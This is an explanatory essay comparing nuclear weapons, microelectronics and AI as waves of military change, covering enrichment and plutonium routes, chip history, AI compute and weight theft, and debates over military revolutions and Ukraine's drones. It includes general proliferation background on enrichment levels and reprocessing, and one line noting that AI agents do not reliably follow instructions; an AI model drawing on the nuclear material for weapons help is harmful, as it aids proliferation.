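# Technology Waves in National Security: How Nuclear Weapons, Microelectronics and AI Changed Military Power, and How States Control or Share Them

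## Nuclear weapons, microelectronics and AI: the background

Strategists often describe nuclear weapons, microelectronics and artificial intelligence (AI) as successive technology waves in national security. A technology wave is a period in which one technology, or a cluster of them, changes military power broadly and within a few decades. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945 and the first integrated circuit from 1958. The kind of AI that now occupies defence ministries developed after 2012. All three technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A reactor can supply a city with electricity or a weapons programme with plutonium, and similar chips go into cars and missiles. Governments have tried to control all three, with very different results. Much of the difference comes from physical facts about what each technology requires and how much of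 it outsiders can see.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms. A reactor lets this chain reaction run slowly and collects the heat, while a bomb lets it run all at once. Few substances can sustain the reaction. The two that matter for weapons are the fissile materials uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, ranks getting enough of them as the largest technical obstacle to building a bomb.

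The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent about 80 per cent of its money on plants to produce fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, the historian Alex Wellerstein found in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Physicists in several countries already knew the basic science. Wellerstein thinks Germany's wartime scientists were not hopelessly far behind on the theory, but Germany never came close to building the industry needed to make a bomb.

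Making bomb fuel from uranium takes an industry because natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and separating it from the rest is slow and expensive. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (an isotope) of the same element that behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, relies on the small difference in weight. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* describes the usual method, in which a plant turns the uranium into gas and spins it in centrifuges. Each pass leaves the gas only a little richer in uranium-235, so the plant needs many passes. The wartime engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had no working centrifuge plant and used three other methods in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the first plant raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9 per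 cent, the second to as much as 23 per cent and the third to 90 per cent.

Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent, and weapon designers prefer 90 per cent or more. NTI estimates that a first-generation bomb needs about 25 kilograms of this weapons-grade material. Reactor fuel is much closer to weapons-grade than these percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant must remove 825 of the other atoms. Removing another 140 brings the mixture to 20 per cent (7 atoms in 35), and removing just 27 more brings it close to 90 per cent (7 in 8). Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, and the effort per atom varies, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, similarly estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90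 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material.

A country that can enrich uranium for its own reactors has done most of the work needed to make bomb material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) notes that operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make such material. A weapons programme does not need a plant of commercial size. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has less than a hundredth of the capacity of the civilian plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, according to figures in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

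Plutonium is a second route to a bomb. It barely exists in nature, but it forms inside any reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Extracting it from the used fuel is called reprocessing. Since plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them, which makes reprocessing easier in principle than enrichment. But used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done by remote control behind heavy shielding. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is a worse mixture than weapon designers would choose, but Kristensen and Korda state that it would work even in a first-generation design.

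Fissile material is scarce only for states trying to build their first nuclear weapons. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), put the world's stock at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the uranium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, which is enough for more than 40,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. In January 2026, nine states together had an estimated 12,187 warheads.

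### Microelectronics

Before 1958, engineers built electronic equipment by soldering separate parts together. One bad joint could disable a whole device, and the weapons of the period contained thousands of joints. In *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, Sarah Kreps (2026) recounts how Jack Kilby, a new engineer at Texas Instruments, avoided this problem while working on an Army contract. He made an integrated circuit, or chip, by building the components into a single piece of semiconductor, a material whose conductivity engineers can control.

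Early chips cost too much for commercial buyers. The Air Force cared more about reliability than price, and it sponsored a demonstration in which Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. It then paid the company to produce chips in quantity. Those orders gave firms the time and money to improve their methods, and prices fell far enough for civilian customers to become the main buyers.

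Component costs kept falling because of how factories make chips. A factory uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, many chips at a time, so a finer pattern yields more components for little extra money. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate while the cost per component fell. Firms then planned their investment around the expectation that this trend, known as Moore's Law, would continue.

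Cheap components gave armed forces affordable computing that fitted into small spaces. A guided missile has to calculate its position, compare it with its intended position and correct its course many times a second, using electronics that fit inside the casing and survive the launch. Once chips could do this at low cost, forces could afford to guide individual bombs. Radar, radios and satellite receivers also benefited, since they depend on processing signals quickly. The US "offset" effort of the 1970s and 1980s was a plan to regain an edge over Soviet forces through better technology. CNA, an American defence research organisation, credits digital microelectronics and information technology with the precision weapons, smart sensors, surveillance systems and military use of GPS that came out of this effort.

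The same race to shrink components reduced the number of manufacturers. Each generation needed a new and more expensive factory, and fewer firms could pay for it. Many companies kept only the design work and sent their designs to specialist manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which could spread the cost of a plant over many customers. Taiwan now has the overwhelming majority of capacity for the most advanced chips. Kreps describes the outcome as awkward for Washington, because the armed forces that paid for the first chips became a minor customer in the market they had started. In 2025 the US government bought about a tenth of Intel, partly to keep advanced manufacturing at home. The armed forces also depend on older types of chip that many weapons use but few factories still make in volume.

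### Artificial intelligence

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, and these strengths are called the model's weights. Training sets these weights automatically. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the network has learned.

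The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building an AI model into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training they refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct answers to mathematical problems that a computer can check. After that the model's weights can stay fixed. Running the model, called inference, means using those weights to calculate an answer to a user's question.

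Compute, the computing power for training or running models, has driven most of the progress. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, reports that building today's largest models took more than ten billion times as much compute as building the largest models of 2010. It also notes that the Toronto team behind a well-known 2012 image-recognition network expected that simply waiting for faster chips would improve its results. That forecast proved correct, and it links AI to microelectronics, because chip factories produce AI's scarcest input.

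AI developers spend heavily on compute and staff. Epoch AI, an industry research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went on the final training runs of models it released; the rest paid for experiments, data generation and other research. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An older Epoch AI estimate put research salaries at between 29 and 49 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model.

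Yet a finished AI model is a file. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, examined what a thief would gain by stealing one. Reproducing a leading model's weights from scratch requires the training data, compute and algorithmic improvements behind them. Someone who has the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. A leading model of that period took up terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary disks. By contrast, someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, and someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory. Some AI developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

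This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models calculate for longer before answering, so a thief with few chips gets less out of a stolen model than its owner does. The means of production also spread, though more slowly than files. Epoch AI argues that because most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leaders could match their results for a fraction of the original cost.

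The abilities of AI models have changed even within 2026. In February, Pruet and colleagues listed translation, useful programming, some kinds of advanced mathematics, and forecasting about as accurate as that of experts. By December, the strongest models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Methods for ensuring that they follow instructions are still imperfect.

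Armed forces use AI for intelligence, cyber operations and planning, and they use narrower systems to recognise images and help guide weapons in the last phase of an attack. Nuclear forces appear to be more cautious. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems. The working assumption is that it is used mainly for maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch decisions, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

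### The three compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Microelectronics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who developed it first | The state: the US government, in secret wartime plants | Firms, with the US armed forces as sponsor and first large buyer | Universities and firms; governments funded decades of basic research |
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced factories, with the machines and skills inside them | Compute, along with expert staff and data |
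| Main civilian use | Electricity | Almost all electronic goods | Office work, programming and research |
| What an outsider can observe | Test explosions, reactors and large plants, plus stocks of material where inspectors have access; small centrifuge plants are easier to hide | Factories and bulk sales, but rarely what a buyer does with a chip | Data centres, chip purchases and released models, but not unreleased models or the uses of a copied one |

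Outsiders cannot count warheads or AI models directly, so they estimate the inputs. Kristensen and Korda base their warhead estimates partly on the fissile material that each state has probably produced, and Epoch AI estimates compute from chip sales and company accounts. The nuclear estimate is more informative because every bomb uses up kilograms of fissile material, so the stock limits the size of an arsenal. A stock of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once, but not how many people possess the model.

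| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a nuclear device in New Mexico, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first nuclear weapon |
| 1958 | Kilby builds an integrated circuit |
| 1965 | Moore describes the regular doubling of components on a chip |
| 1971 | Intel sells the first commercial single-chip microprocessor |
| 1991 | US-led forces use precision-guided weapons prominently in the Gulf War |
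| 2012 | The Toronto team's neural network beats earlier image-recognition systems |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeats a leading professional at the board game Go |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | OpenAI introduces models that reason at length before answering |
| February 2026 | New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires without a replacement |
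| Mid-2026 | The US government places export controls on advanced AI models, then relaxes some of them |
| December 2026 | AI agents routinely complete day-long software tasks |

Listing entries in sequence like this can suggest a pattern that the history may not support. Chips took decades to spread through armies and economies, whereas two atomic bombs changed strategy within a week. Three questions therefore need separate answers. Are these technologies waves, meaning that they bring broad military change within a few decades? How does each affect a country's military advantage and the stability of deterrence between nuclear powers? And how can states control these technologies, or share them with allies and even rivals, when nuclear weapons depend on rare metal, chips depend on a few factories, and a trained AI model is a file?

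## Military revolutions: does technology change war in waves?

The idea that technology changes war in waves combines four premises, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Major military changes cluster in time, with calmer periods between them.
2. Each change makes armed forces far more effective.
3. States that do not adapt lose wars or fall behind.
4. Technology is the main cause.

A defence ministry that accepts all four claims will buy new equipment as fast as it can. One that doubts the last may see more to gain from training and reorganisation, even if it accepts the other three.

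### Krepinevich's ten revolutions

Strategists usually discuss the question in terms of military revolutions, or "revolutions in military affairs". Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, gave an influential definition in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest in 1994. In his account, a military revolution requires four elements: new technology, weapons systems that use it, new methods of fighting and new organisations. Together they change the character of war and dramatically increase the effectiveness of armed forces, often tenfold or more.

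Krepinevich's clearest example is the fall of France in 1940. British and French tank forces roughly matched Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But Germany had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together and had built units to do so, and it conquered France in six weeks. Krepinevich therefore thinks new technology makes a military revolution possible but is not the main cause. In his view, armed forces that miss a revolution have usually failed to reorganise around equipment they could obtain.

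He counts as many as ten revolutions since the fourteenth century:

| Revolution | Approximate period | New technology | New methods and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Early 1300s | Longbow | Archers fight beside dismounted men-at-arms |
| Artillery | From the 1420s | Longer and cheaper cannon, better gunpowder | Siege trains; defenders leave their castles to fight in the open |
| Sail and shot | 1490s–1650 | Heavy guns on sailing ships | Warships become gun platforms instead of floating garrisons |
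| Fortress | 1500s | Low, thick walls with bastions | Sieges last months or years |
| Gunpowder | 1550s–1630s | Muskets that pierce armour | Long lines of infantry fire in turn |
| Napoleonic | 1790s–1800s | Lighter, standardised cannon | Mass conscription, self-sufficient divisions |
| Land warfare | Mid-1800s–1914 | Railways, telegraph, rifled guns | Fast movement of large armies, entrenchment |
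| Naval | 1840s–1906 | Steam power, metal hulls, long-range guns, submarines | Submarine blockade and attacks on merchant ships |
| Interwar | 1918–1939 | Better engines and aircraft, radio, radar | Tank divisions, carrier groups, bomber forces |
| Nuclear | 1945–about 1960 | Nuclear warheads, ballistic missiles | Deterrence, missile forces |

These dates only weakly support the premise that changes cluster. Four revolutions fall between the 1420s and the mid-1600s, and then none begins until the 1790s, but ten events scattered at random over six centuries would also bunch in places. The naval transition took about half a century and the nuclear one about fifteen years, so the revolutions lack the regular rhythm some economists look for in long waves of growth.

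Krepinevich does not claim that military revolutions come at regular intervals. He argues that a change lasting decades can still be a revolution rather than an evolution, because armed forces recognise fairly suddenly that their old methods no longer work, just as water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. This argument makes a revolution depend partly on what officers believe, which is a weakness because they can believe in a revolution that never comes.

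Krepinevich draws seven lessons from the record. First, as in 1940, technology gives an advantage only when combined with new methods and organisations. Second, an early lead rarely lasts. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship, in 1906, and Germany had partly caught up by 1910. Third, countries can specialise, as Japan did in naval aviation. Fourth, armed forces can accept a revolution without a war to prove it, as navies did when they gave up sail. Fifth, some armed forces will miss a revolution even when a war does prove it. The French army changed little after watching Germany overrun Poland. Sixth, the technology often comes from civilian life, as railways did. Early gun founders also borrowed their casting method from makers of church bells. Seventh, a revolution need not raise the cost of armed forces. Archers were cheaper than men-at-arms, and he considers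 nuclear weapons cheap for the power they offer.

Several of these lessons weaken the premise that states that adapt late lose. The Soviet Union was unprepared for German methods in 1941 and suffered enormous destruction, but it learned and won. France was also unprepared and was defeated before it could learn. How much a state suffers for adapting late seems to depend on whether war comes before it catches up and whether it can survive the first defeats.

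### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons fit the wave idea better than anything else on the list. Two bombs changed strategists' thinking within a week in August 1945, although the missiles, doctrine and new organisations (including the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces and the American nuclear submarine force) took until about 1960 to develop. Hardware alone did not complete the change, but the technology clearly came first and drove the rest. That is much less true of the Napoleonic wars, where conscription mattered at least as much as lighter cannon.

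Nuclear weapons enormously increased destructive power, but it is harder to say that they made armed forces more effective. Once both superpowers had large stockpiles, some observers concluded that the weapons were useful only for deterring war. On that view, they made a state far more able to destroy an opponent without making it correspondingly more able to win.

Adapting to a military revolution could even do harm. The US Air Force was right that nuclear weapons had revolutionized war, but in the 1950s and 1960s it rebuilt itself around the belief that future wars would be nuclear. It then had to fight a conventional war in Vietnam with aircraft designed to deliver nuclear bombs. The political scientist Stephen Biddle (2023), in *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World*, uses this case to argue that armed forces can innovate too much.

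### The Gulf War

In early 1991 a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army occupying Kuwait. Many observers credited the victory to the sensors and guided weapons that cheap microelectronics had made possible, and thought a new era of warfare had begun.

Krepinevich disagreed about the timing. American aircraft had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in the 1972 "Linebacker" operations, roughly as many as in the Gulf War, and US forces in 1991 had no major new organisations or dramatically new doctrine. He called the Gulf War a precursor war and compared it to Cambrai in 1917, when nearly 500 British tanks broke through the German lines within hours but the British had no plan for what to do next.

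Biddle denied that the 1991 Gulf War was evidence of a military revolution. In *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), he tries to explain why so few coalition troops died. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a death rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. Even the best published forecast of coalition deaths had been three times too high.

Neither air power nor better tanks explains this number on its own. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. US Marines attacked in tanks of 1960s design and lost fewer than the Army did of its modern ones. Iraqi incompetence doesn't fully explain the number either, because earlier armies had fought about as badly without losing so one-sidedly.

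Biddle's own explanation is that coalition troops' technology let them exploit Iraqi mistakes far more severely than older weapons would have. His main evidence is a battle on 26 February at a map line called 73 Easting, where three American cavalry troops destroyed a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which showed where the tanks were and did not stop shells. Their lookouts sent no warning. During weeks of bombing, crews had also learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans arrived. The Americans could see through the storm with thermal sights, which detect heat.

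The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, and the Army had rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation. This let analysts fight it again with different equipment and different mistakes:

| US technology | Iraqi mistakes | US formation | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | Concentrated | About 2 |
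| As in 1991 | No warning only | Concentrated | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | Concentrated | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated | 40 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | Strung out | More than 25 |

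The Americans, with their technology unchanged, lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles once the Iraqis corrected both mistakes. Correcting only one hardly helped the Iraqis. But the technology mattered too: without thermal sights and air supremacy, American losses rose from 2 to 40 against an enemy that fought as badly as before. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change much less in a war between equally skilled ones.

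The simulation covers a single battle, and the defence without mistakes is an extreme case. As Biddle explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), the program gives the Iraqi crews American levels of skill in everything except the mistakes that analysts add. Few armies are that good, so against most opponents a skilled force with better technology might still achieve the kind of jump that Krepinevich describes.

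Biddle answers several critics in the same paper. Thomas Keaney gave more credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed the coalition's better awareness of the battlefield. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough. He cited Wadi al Batin, where he said Iraqi tanks hit American M1 tanks at close range but could not penetrate their armour. Biddle replies that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits there and still knocked out four M1s, so better gunners could have done serious damage. The two disagree partly because Press is explaining a one-sided victory, which has many precedents, while Biddle is explaining a loss rate that has none.

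### The case for continuity

Biddle applies the same reasoning to the past century. Armies have long had weapons that can annihilate troops who mass in the open, and they have learned to survive by dispersing, using cover and concealment, and keeping reserves behind deep defences. Attackers use combined arms, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers protect one another as they advance. Armies that do all this well are hard to defeat whatever equipment the enemy has, while those that do it badly suffer heavy losses. Biddle calls these methods the modern system and thinks they explain results better than technology does.

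One argument for this view is that the same equipment has produced opposite results. In 1918 German infantry broke through the Allied lines in an offensive with a million soldiers and nine tanks. In 1944 the British relied heavily on tanks in Operation Goodwood, and lost a third of their armour on the continent in three days without breaking through. Both sides had drones throughout the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, and the results were just as mixed. Ukraine retook 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv in one counteroffensive in 2022, while Russia needed ten months to take the city of Bakhmut.

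In an opinion article for Military Times, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle estimates that artillery caused about two casualties per hundred shells in the First World War and three in the Second. He puts the rate at about eight for Ukrainian artillery, which often uses drones to find targets. He describes this as a steady rise of about 0.05 casualties per hundred shells each year since 1914, with no sudden break.

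The Ukrainian figure assumes that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties and that Ukraine's defence ministry counted those casualties correctly. Vandenbroeck's *The Ukraine Trenches*, a reworded copy of a longer essay by Biddle, gives 146,820 Russian casualties and about 1.65 million shells for the first year of the war. With the 85 per cent share, that yields 7.6 casualties per hundred shells. A country at war may well overstate enemy losses. If the true number was half as large, the rate would be 3.8, barely above that of the Second World War, which would strengthen Biddle's case.

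A bigger problem is that the trend rests on three data points, with none between 1945 and 2022. The rate could have risen slowly for eighty years, or stayed near three and then jumped when drones arrived. The measure also counts drones only when they help artillery, but since 2023 drones themselves have become the main cause of death.

### Drones in Ukraine

By 2026 drones were causing 75 to 85 per cent of front-line casualties, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's Council on Foreign Relations article, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Such figures are uncertain because a drone may find a target for artillery or finish off a tank that a mine has already stopped. Even so, this is a large change from when Biddle could assume that artillery caused 85 per cent of casualties.

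Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the change amounts to a revolution. Precision weapons used to be expensive, so Western forces bought few of them. Ukraine reportedly made and used four million drones in 2025, most of them small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by live video. Delta, a software system, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers, and lets units strike within minutes of finding a target. Any large group of troops therefore comes under attack before it reaches the enemy, and Russia now mostly sends forward groups of a few soldiers instead of big formations.

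Zagorodnyuk's most important claim is that an air force that has cleared the sky of piloted aircraft may still face thousands of drones flying near ground level. Western armies expect to defeat the enemy's aircraft first and then move freely on the ground. If Zagorodnyuk is right, this central part of Western doctrine no longer works.

In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, Layton Mandle of the US Army War College denies that drones are revolutionary. His article appears to date from around the start of 2025, since he treats December 2024 announcements as recent and expects peace talks in 2025. He argues that drones had not changed the course of the war, still needed human operators, and were becoming less effective because of countermeasures. According to reports he cites, FPV drones destroyed only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and most of their strikes hit vehicles that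 mines or missiles had already immobilised.

Zagorodnyuk and Mandle agree on much of the evidence. Both put Ukraine's output at around four million drones a year. They also accept that Ukraine is short of soldiers, that tanks and artillery remain necessary, and that humans still do most of the thinking behind drone attacks. They disagree about what counts as a military revolution. Zagorodnyuk thinks one occurs when new technology makes established doctrine unreliable and forces lasting changes in how armies fight and organise. Mandle looks for decisive strategic results, conventional forces becoming obsolete and machines replacing soldiers.

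Mandle's standard is so demanding that even nuclear weapons might fail it, since they have neither replaced soldiers nor made conventional forces obsolete. He also treats Ukraine's creation of a separate Unmanned Systems Forces as a sign that earlier, more independent drone units were a temporary adaptation. But under Krepinevich's definition, a new branch of the armed forces built around a new weapon is evidence for a revolution.

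Zagorodnyuk's argument has a different gap. Neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air, so their war cannot show how drones would fare against a force that does. He points to Iranian drone attacks on US forces and on allied infrastructure in the Middle East, where defenders often fired interceptors that cost far more than the drones. These attacks show that air superiority does not stop every drone, but not that drones could stop a modern army from advancing under its own aircraft.

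Events since Mandle wrote have weakened his claim about results. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because of drones, and kept gaining ground through the spring after a year of Russian advances. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces were combining air and ground robots to recapture territory while risking fewer soldiers, which is also relevant to Mandle's point about replacing people. Still, 78 square miles is about a thirtieth of what Ukraine retook around Kharkiv in 2022, and Horowitz and colleagues think the improvement may not make a settlement more likely. Frank Ledwidge, of the University of Portsmouth, expects manpower, industry and political will to decide the war, rather than any single weapon.

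The slow pace of the fighting does not settle the argument either, because both sides can explain it. Russian forces near Kharkiv advanced about 50 metres a day on average, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, while the French and British advanced 80 metres a day on the Somme in 1916. Zagorodnyuk can attribute the slow Russian advance to drones. But there were no drones on the Somme, and Biddle can attribute the slow pace in both cases to deep and well-manned defences.

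A better test is whether hiding and spreading out still protect soldiers. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, argue that this protection is collapsing, because drones can follow soldiers into trenches and through windows. Drones are also cheap. In Vandenbroeck's version of Biddle's essay, dispersal works partly because a guided shell costing $100,000 is too expensive to fire at two soldiers in a foxhole, and a cheap drone removes much of that protection. But Ukrainian troops now move at night, in bad weather and under trees, hang nets over supply roads and attack Russian radar and jamming equipment. Biddle describes this kind of adaptation, and it evidently still saves lives. His account will survive, with more dispersal and slower movement, if these methods keep working as drones multiply, but not if losses stay high even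 among skilled troops who use them all.

AI could change the result in either direction. Mandle thinks swarms of fully autonomous drones would be revolutionary, because human operators could not react fast enough to stop them. The systems in use in 2026 were less autonomous. Ukraine's TFL-1, for example, can finish an attack on its own if jamming cuts its link, but only after a person has chosen the target. Zagorodnyuk judged in April that fully autonomous weapons were still immature.

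### Choosing revolutions in hindsight

Historians draw up lists of military revolutions knowing how the wars ended, which makes some premises about these revolutions easy to confirm. If a change counts as a revolution only when it greatly raised military effectiveness, then the premise that revolutions greatly raise effectiveness is true by definition and does not help predict whether the next promising technology will do so. The lists also leave out armed forces that reorganised around ideas that failed.

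Richard Hundley's RAND study *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999) estimates that there have probably been as many failed military revolutions as successful ones, and that the value of a new approach often remains in doubt until battle proves it. Biddle gives the example of the US Army, which was impressed by guided anti-tank missiles in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and adopted a doctrine of shallow, static defence that relied on their firepower. The doctrine proved ineffective, and the Army replaced it with a more traditional one.

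Authors disagree even about which cases were successful revolutions. Krepinevich includes railways and the telegraph, while Zagorodnyuk says they left the basic logic of battlefield doctrine intact. Zagorodnyuk sees the industrial warfare of the First World War as a profound change, but Krepinevich sees it as the late stage of a change that began in the mid-1800s. Hundley defines a revolution as a change that makes a core skill of a leading military power obsolete or creates a new kind of skill, whether or not technology is the cause.

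Whether microelectronics and AI have brought one wave of change or two over the past thirty years also depends on the definition. In 1994 Krepinevich thought a revolution in finding and precisely hitting targets had begun and might take from ten years to several decades, so Ukraine's drones could be a late part of it. Mandle also treats the drones as a further step in one long information revolution. Zagorodnyuk considers them a new revolution, separate from the precision revolution of the 1990s. A fair test of whether technology changes war in waves would need a list of promising technologies drawn up before anyone knew which of them would matter.

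## General-purpose technologies: slow and broad change

Krepinevich's list of military revolutions mixes weapons, such as the longbow and the nuclear warhead, with inventions that spread through whole economies, such as steam power. Economists call inventions like steam power general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, have uses in most sectors, and deliver their full benefits only after complementary changes in other technologies and in the way people work. Electricity is the standard example. Early factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor.

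Chips have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. The number of components on a chip kept doubling for decades, few industries can now do without chips, and armed forces needed new sensors, munitions and training before cheap computing changed how they fought. AI plausibly qualifies too. Models have improved quickly since 2012, and one model can do many kinds of work. Pruet and colleagues add that fitting these models into useful workflows still takes great effort, which is the third mark. The second mark, wide use, is the least certain. Office workers and programmers have taken up AI quickly, but most industries have not yet rebuilt their work around it as factories did around electric motors.

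The atomic bomb lacks the second mark because fission has few uses, although nuclear weapons did improve and needed missiles and submarines to reach their full effect. In *Engines of power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind accept that nuclear weapons affected strategy in complicated and unpredictable ways, but argue that all those effects came from a small set of applications. They exclude aircraft engines for the same reason. As a rough test, they note that armed forces can electrify or computerise, but no such verb exists for the aircraft engine.

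The bomb came fast enough to count as a technology wave, but only its consequences were broad. Electricity had many uses but spread slowly. The first practical dynamo dates from 1866, and Ding and Dafoe think electricity had reached a wide range of military uses only by the Second World War, almost eighty years later. Chips fall in between, with 33 years from Kilby's circuit to the Gulf War. All three count as waves only if "broad" can refer to either consequences or uses. The difference matters to governments because the United States could get the bomb through one crash programme, but no army could have electrified itself that way, as Russia discovered before 1914.

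### Inventing first or spreading fastest

The idea of technology waves draws heavily on economics. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev argued that prices and output in capitalist countries rose and fell in long waves of about fifty years. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed these waves to bursts of innovation, first in steam power and textiles, then in railways, then in electricity and chemicals. The statistical evidence for the waves has always been weak, because industrial history covers only about five of them.

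Political scientists built a theory of national power on this idea. They argue that each burst of innovation creates a few fast-growing new industries, called leading sectors. The country that dominates innovation in these sectors earns monopoly profits until others catch up, and those profits help it become the leading power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarises the source of that power as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

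Ding rejects this account in his Oxford thesis (2021) and in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the largest gains go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest, whether or not that country invented it. Spreading the technology matters because it has so many potential users. As he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, a new chemical process helps chemical firms, but electricity can raise output in nearly every sector. Spreading such a technology depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. Ding therefore looks at the institutions that train engineers, from the evening lectures of British mechanics' institutes to modern degrees in computer science.

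The two theories often predict the same winner. Britain led the first industrial revolution both in new industries and in the spread of machinery. The predictions differ for Germany, which had the best chemists of the late nineteenth century. The United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes more widely and became the more productive economy. The predictions also differ for Japan, which dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors in the 1980s. The theory based on leading sectors implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread further through the American economy. He and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

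In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. These two figures must be based on different measures. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people producing 85 per cent as much each would give about 42 per cent of American output. The high value of the yen probably explains the larger figure. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows. Japan would have needed about twice the American output per person to overtake the United States, and no plausible spread of computers would have achieved that.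 The case still supports the narrower claim that leading in electronics did not make the rest of Japan's economy productive.

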